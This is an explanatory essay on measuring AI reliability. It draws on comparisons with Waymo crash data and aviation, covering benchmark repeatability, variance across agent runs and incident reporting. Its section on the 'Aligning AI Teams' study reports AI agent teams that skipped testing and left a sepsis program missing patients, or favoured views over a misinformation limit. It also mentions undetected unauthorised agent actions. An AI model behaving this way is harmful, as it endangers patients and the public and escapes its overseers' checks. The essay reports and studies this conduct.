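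Waymo's cars show a similar reduction in airbag deployments, which suggests that empty cars explain little of the difference in injuries. A taxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, but a Waymo car's airbags deploy whether or not it carries a passenger.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also can't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's cities has much snow. Analysts caution that its cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo combines results from all the software versions it has used, so the record describes an average of past versions rather than the current one.

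An independent study found a difference in the same direction, but it was largest in a different place. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

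San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the three cities in the IIHS study and the largest in Waymo's own figures. The two analyses cover different years and count different events, since a police-reportable crash may not injure anyone. Waymo also gives busier districts more weight, which may raise the human rate in San Francisco. Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers in both analyses, but the ranking of cities depends on the method.

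### The freeway suspension of November 2026

California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, although the company's crash record was still good (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101.

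The department acted after repeated incidents. Those on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the cars kept entering construction zones, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, calls this Waymo's second freeway halt of the year in California. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. Before the ban, the cars could use freeways in five of 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. They still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

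The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It also includes only crashes, so a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anything is not counted. In aviation terms, these events were incidents rather than accidents.

Calculating a freeway incursion rate would require both a count and the freeway mileage. For hypothetical totals of 5 million and 50 million freeway miles, the three entries by Waymo's cars on Route 101 would amount to 0.6 and 0.06 per million miles, respectively. It isn't clear that the count should be three, because the cars entered the same closure and probably made the same mistake. A comparison with human drivers would be harder still, since a person who drives into a closure and out again seldom appears in a crash report.

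The state stopped allowing Waymo on one kind of road and left its permission for the others in place, much as the FAA can change an airline's authorised areas. Regulators can do this with a driverless car because freeways and city streets are easy to tell apart.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

General-purpose AI systems can score high accuracy on tests and still perform unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

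*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of questions, each made up of one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variations, those models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

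Much of that fall is arithmetic. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, its chance of getting four in a row right is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

or 88.5%. The stricter measure doesn't necessarily reveal a new weakness, but it may be the more relevant one for a company that wants to run the same simple task unattended all day.

Neither figure measures how often models make errors in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would probably produce fewer errors.

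Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbols. As with the purposes of general aviation flights, a share of failures is not a failure rate. If visual questions were half of all attempts, their error rate would be 2.7 times that of the rest:

(73% ÷ 50%) ÷ (27% ÷ 50%) ≈ 2.7

If they were only a third of attempts, it would be 5.4 times as high.

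Other tests also find that vision is a weak point. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy, based on 2,876 questions in seven categories of visual task. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies the causes of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks that call for intuitive judgements about images. Errors in perceiving what was visible caused 53% of the failures, wrong inferences about what the image implied 41%, and faulty abstract reasoning 5%.

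When five or more models failed a task in that study, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Asking a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer visual mistakes than it would if the models failed independently.

#### Repeated runs of longer tasks

On longer tasks, agents also give different results from one run to the next. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 attempted 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures behave. Five runs of each task gave an estimated 96.5% chance of at least one success in three tries, but only a 77.1% chance of three successes in three. For the same model and tasks, the failure rate is therefore 3.5% if failure means failing all three tries, and 22.9%, more than six times as high, if it means failing at least one.

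*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeats 50 tasks under identical conditions and checks how often the result changes. The result changed on 18% of tasks for the steadiest model, GPT-Sol, and on 46% for the least steady, Sonnet. The average score barely changed because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others, so the average alone would make the agents look stable.

In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet succeeded at 24 at least once but at only 12 every time. It succeeded in 19.3% of individual runs. If every task had been equally hard, five successes in a row would have been extremely rare:

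0.193⁵ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. In fact, Sonnet completed all five runs on 13.8% of tasks. Some tasks were reliably within its ability and many were not, so the average of 19.3% describes few of them. About 78% of the variation in its scores was between tasks, and the rest was between runs of the same task. For this agent, then, what someone asked it to do mattered far more than luck.

Sonnet's results varied between runs on 25.3% of the 87 tasks in one set of runs, but on 46% of a 50-task subset in another. A customer who wants to know how reliable an agent is on a particular job needs repeated runs of that job.

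The role of a model within a program also determines which error rates matter. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses results for GPT-4, an older model, on block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4 produced a valid first plan for 40 of 100 puzzles. When it checked plans, it had two error rates, one for accepting bad plans and one for rejecting good ones. An average of these three figures would be of little use to a developer, because accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one have different consequences.

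### One agent and a team of agents

A model can also make different safety choices depending on whether it works alone or with copies of itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming projects and ten consulting proposals. The researchers used five models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. On the programming projects, each team had a project manager and eight programmers, and the researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

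The first project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. With t patients treated out of 100, the average cost in dollars is

500 + 35t

The budget therefore covers 14 treatments, but 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and it shows how far the agents favoured patients over savings.

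The second project was a program to recommend news articles, with a limit on misinformation and a target for views. These goals also conflicted, because the most popular articles were mostly false. The table shows how far the average team fell below the average single agent.

| Model | Sepsis, percentage points below a single agent | News, percentage points below a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
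| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the gap on the sepsis project is equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The same model had the smallest gap on the news project. A developer could not have predicted the team's behaviour from single-agent tests, or one project's result from the other's. The two scores measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the models still ranked differently on the two projects.

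On the consulting proposals, which ranged from waste management to evading sanctions, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap on an ethics score. Opus 4.7 had some gaps, and the other models had smaller ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Each agent had a sensible reason to stay within its own assignment, but no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

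Neither extra communication nor several kinds of review reliably closed the gap. On the sepsis project, a group chat closed about half of it on average, but that gain was not statistically significant. The reviews fell short even when reviewers were told to consider safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had authority to change any part of the program. The NTSB's case for dispatchers similarly depends on giving someone clear responsibility for a flight.

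The experiment is limited because all five models come from one developer and both programming projects forced a conflict between goals, which many real tasks don't. The researchers chose these projects because earlier work had found a gap there. The results therefore show that team use can differ sharply from solo use, but not how often it does.

### Conversation length and stage of a task

A long conversation gives a model more opportunities to fail than a short one, even if no message is riskier than another. Suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000 at every turn. The chance of at least one failure in n turns is

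1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 1.0% for 10 turns and 9.5% for 100. This is only the effect of exposure, like more hours of cruise on a longer flight. To show that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a developer would have to show that the failure rate per turn is higher at turn 100 than at turn 1.

Dividing the failures at each turn by the number of conversations that reached that turn would give a failure rate for each turn. Comparing these rates could mislead, because people who write a hundred messages may be discussing different subjects from people who write three. A better comparison would put the same request at different points in otherwise similar conversations.

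Evidence on how the number of turns affects performance is mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that splitting a task over several turns mainly makes models less reliable. However, in its own tests on finding the cause of faults in computer systems, a model that had to answer in one step failed all three attempts on 26% of the cases, compared with 14% to 16% for two agents that could investigate over several steps.

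The two findings are compatible because the model used the extra turns to receive its task in pieces in one case and to gather evidence in the other. Conversation length alone is therefore a poor equivalent of a phase of flight, since the tenth turn of one conversation may involve different work from the tenth turn of another.

The stage of a task is a closer match. The sepsis project had recognisable stages at which an agent could catch a dangerous program: testing it, noticing the harm and fixing it. Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the gap between single agents and teams remained after accounting for each stage in turn:

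| Accounting for | Remaining gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model and arrangement only | 24.1 |
| Whether any agent tested the program | 18.4 |
| Also, whether any agent noticed harm | 16.8 |
| Also, whether any agent attempted a fix | 3.9 |

The three stages together account for 84% of the gap. The largest drop, 12.9 points, comes with the attempt to fix the program, which suggests that a safety rule aimed only at testing would leave much of the gap. The drop for each stage could change if the analysis took the stages in a different order, just as investigators can assign an accident to a different phase if they change their classification rule.

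The classification may also be biased, because the AI model that read each run's records and decided which stages had taken place already knew the final result. Srinivasan and colleagues told it not to reason backwards from the result and required a quotation as evidence for every positive finding, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. On the news project, the stages consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Task stages may be useful for deciding where to add a check, but they don't yet have a stable risk profile like those Boeing can calculate for landing or cruise.

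### Incident counts without exposure

Waymo's figures come from real operation, while the studies of general-purpose models are tests. A test's designers choose its cases, which may not match what customers use the model for. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that test results apply to real use only as far as the test resembles it.

Waymo can publish a crash rate because it records both its crashes and the miles its cars drive. Federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Researchers can download both sets of data and repeat the analysis.

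AI developers' disclosures of incidents in 2026 describe cases in which something went wrong but don't give the number of tasks that could have produced such a case. Without that number, nobody can calculate incidents per task or per hour of an agent's work. Nor can anyone compare these rates between developers, or between an agent's use inside the company and its use by customers.

An incident count can't be converted into a rate without the number of tasks completed. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents. If its agents completed 1 million tasks, the rate is 20 per million, but if they completed 100 million, it is 0.2 per million. A rival with five incidents could have a higher or lower rate than either. If most of the incidents involved agents with internet access, even the total number of tasks would be insufficient, because the relevant exposure would be the number of tasks with that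 access.

The numerator is also uncertain. An airliner crash is hard to miss, but an agent's unauthorised action may go unnoticed unless someone checks its records. If a company improves its monitoring and detects twice the share of incidents it did before, its count will double even though its agents' behaviour hasn't changed. A company that publishes more incidents than its rivals may simply be monitoring its agents more closely. Disclosures are still useful as case studies, just as an accident report can reveal a faulty procedure without giving a rate.

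### The size of the spread

Most of the differences researchers have measured within AI systems are smaller than the largest ones in aviation. The ratios below don't all measure the same kind of harm, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Comparison | Ratio of rates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US general aviation against airlines, all accidents | about 25 to 40 | Field record |
| US general aviation against airlines, fatal accidents | about 110 to 230 | Field record |
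| A minute of landing against a minute of cruise, fatal accidents on large jets | about 200 | Field record and a model flight |
| Waymo's injury crashes per mile, Los Angeles against Austin | 1.7 | Field record |
| Waymo's injury crashes relative to human drivers', front-to-rear against intersection | 14 | Field record and an estimated benchmark |
| Errors on Humanity's First Exam, visual against other questions | 2.7 if visual questions are half of attempts | Test and an assumption |

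Waymo's results vary little between cities partly because the company chooses where its cars drive and leaves freeways out of its published comparison. US aviation would also look more uniform if its statistics covered only scheduled airlines.

For general-purpose systems, the tests are often too small to detect a spread as wide as aviation's. Humanity's First Exam, for example, has 52 questions on following constraints but only 8 on cause and effect. A model that answered all 52 correctly could still have a true error rate of about 6% on constraints, and one that answered all 8 correctly could have a rate of about 31% on cause and effect. Repeating the same questions would add less information than asking new ones. If a model fails 20% of the time in its worst use, a tester would need about 1,500 independent trials of its best use without a failure to show that this use is a hundred times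 safer, with a failure rate below 0.2%.

The spread in failure rates across everyday uses is still unknown. It could be wider than in these tests, since everyday requests include many that are far easier than anything a tester would select, and long, unsupervised tasks that are harder. To measure it, the companies that hold the records would need to provide failure counts and task counts for the same uses over the same period.
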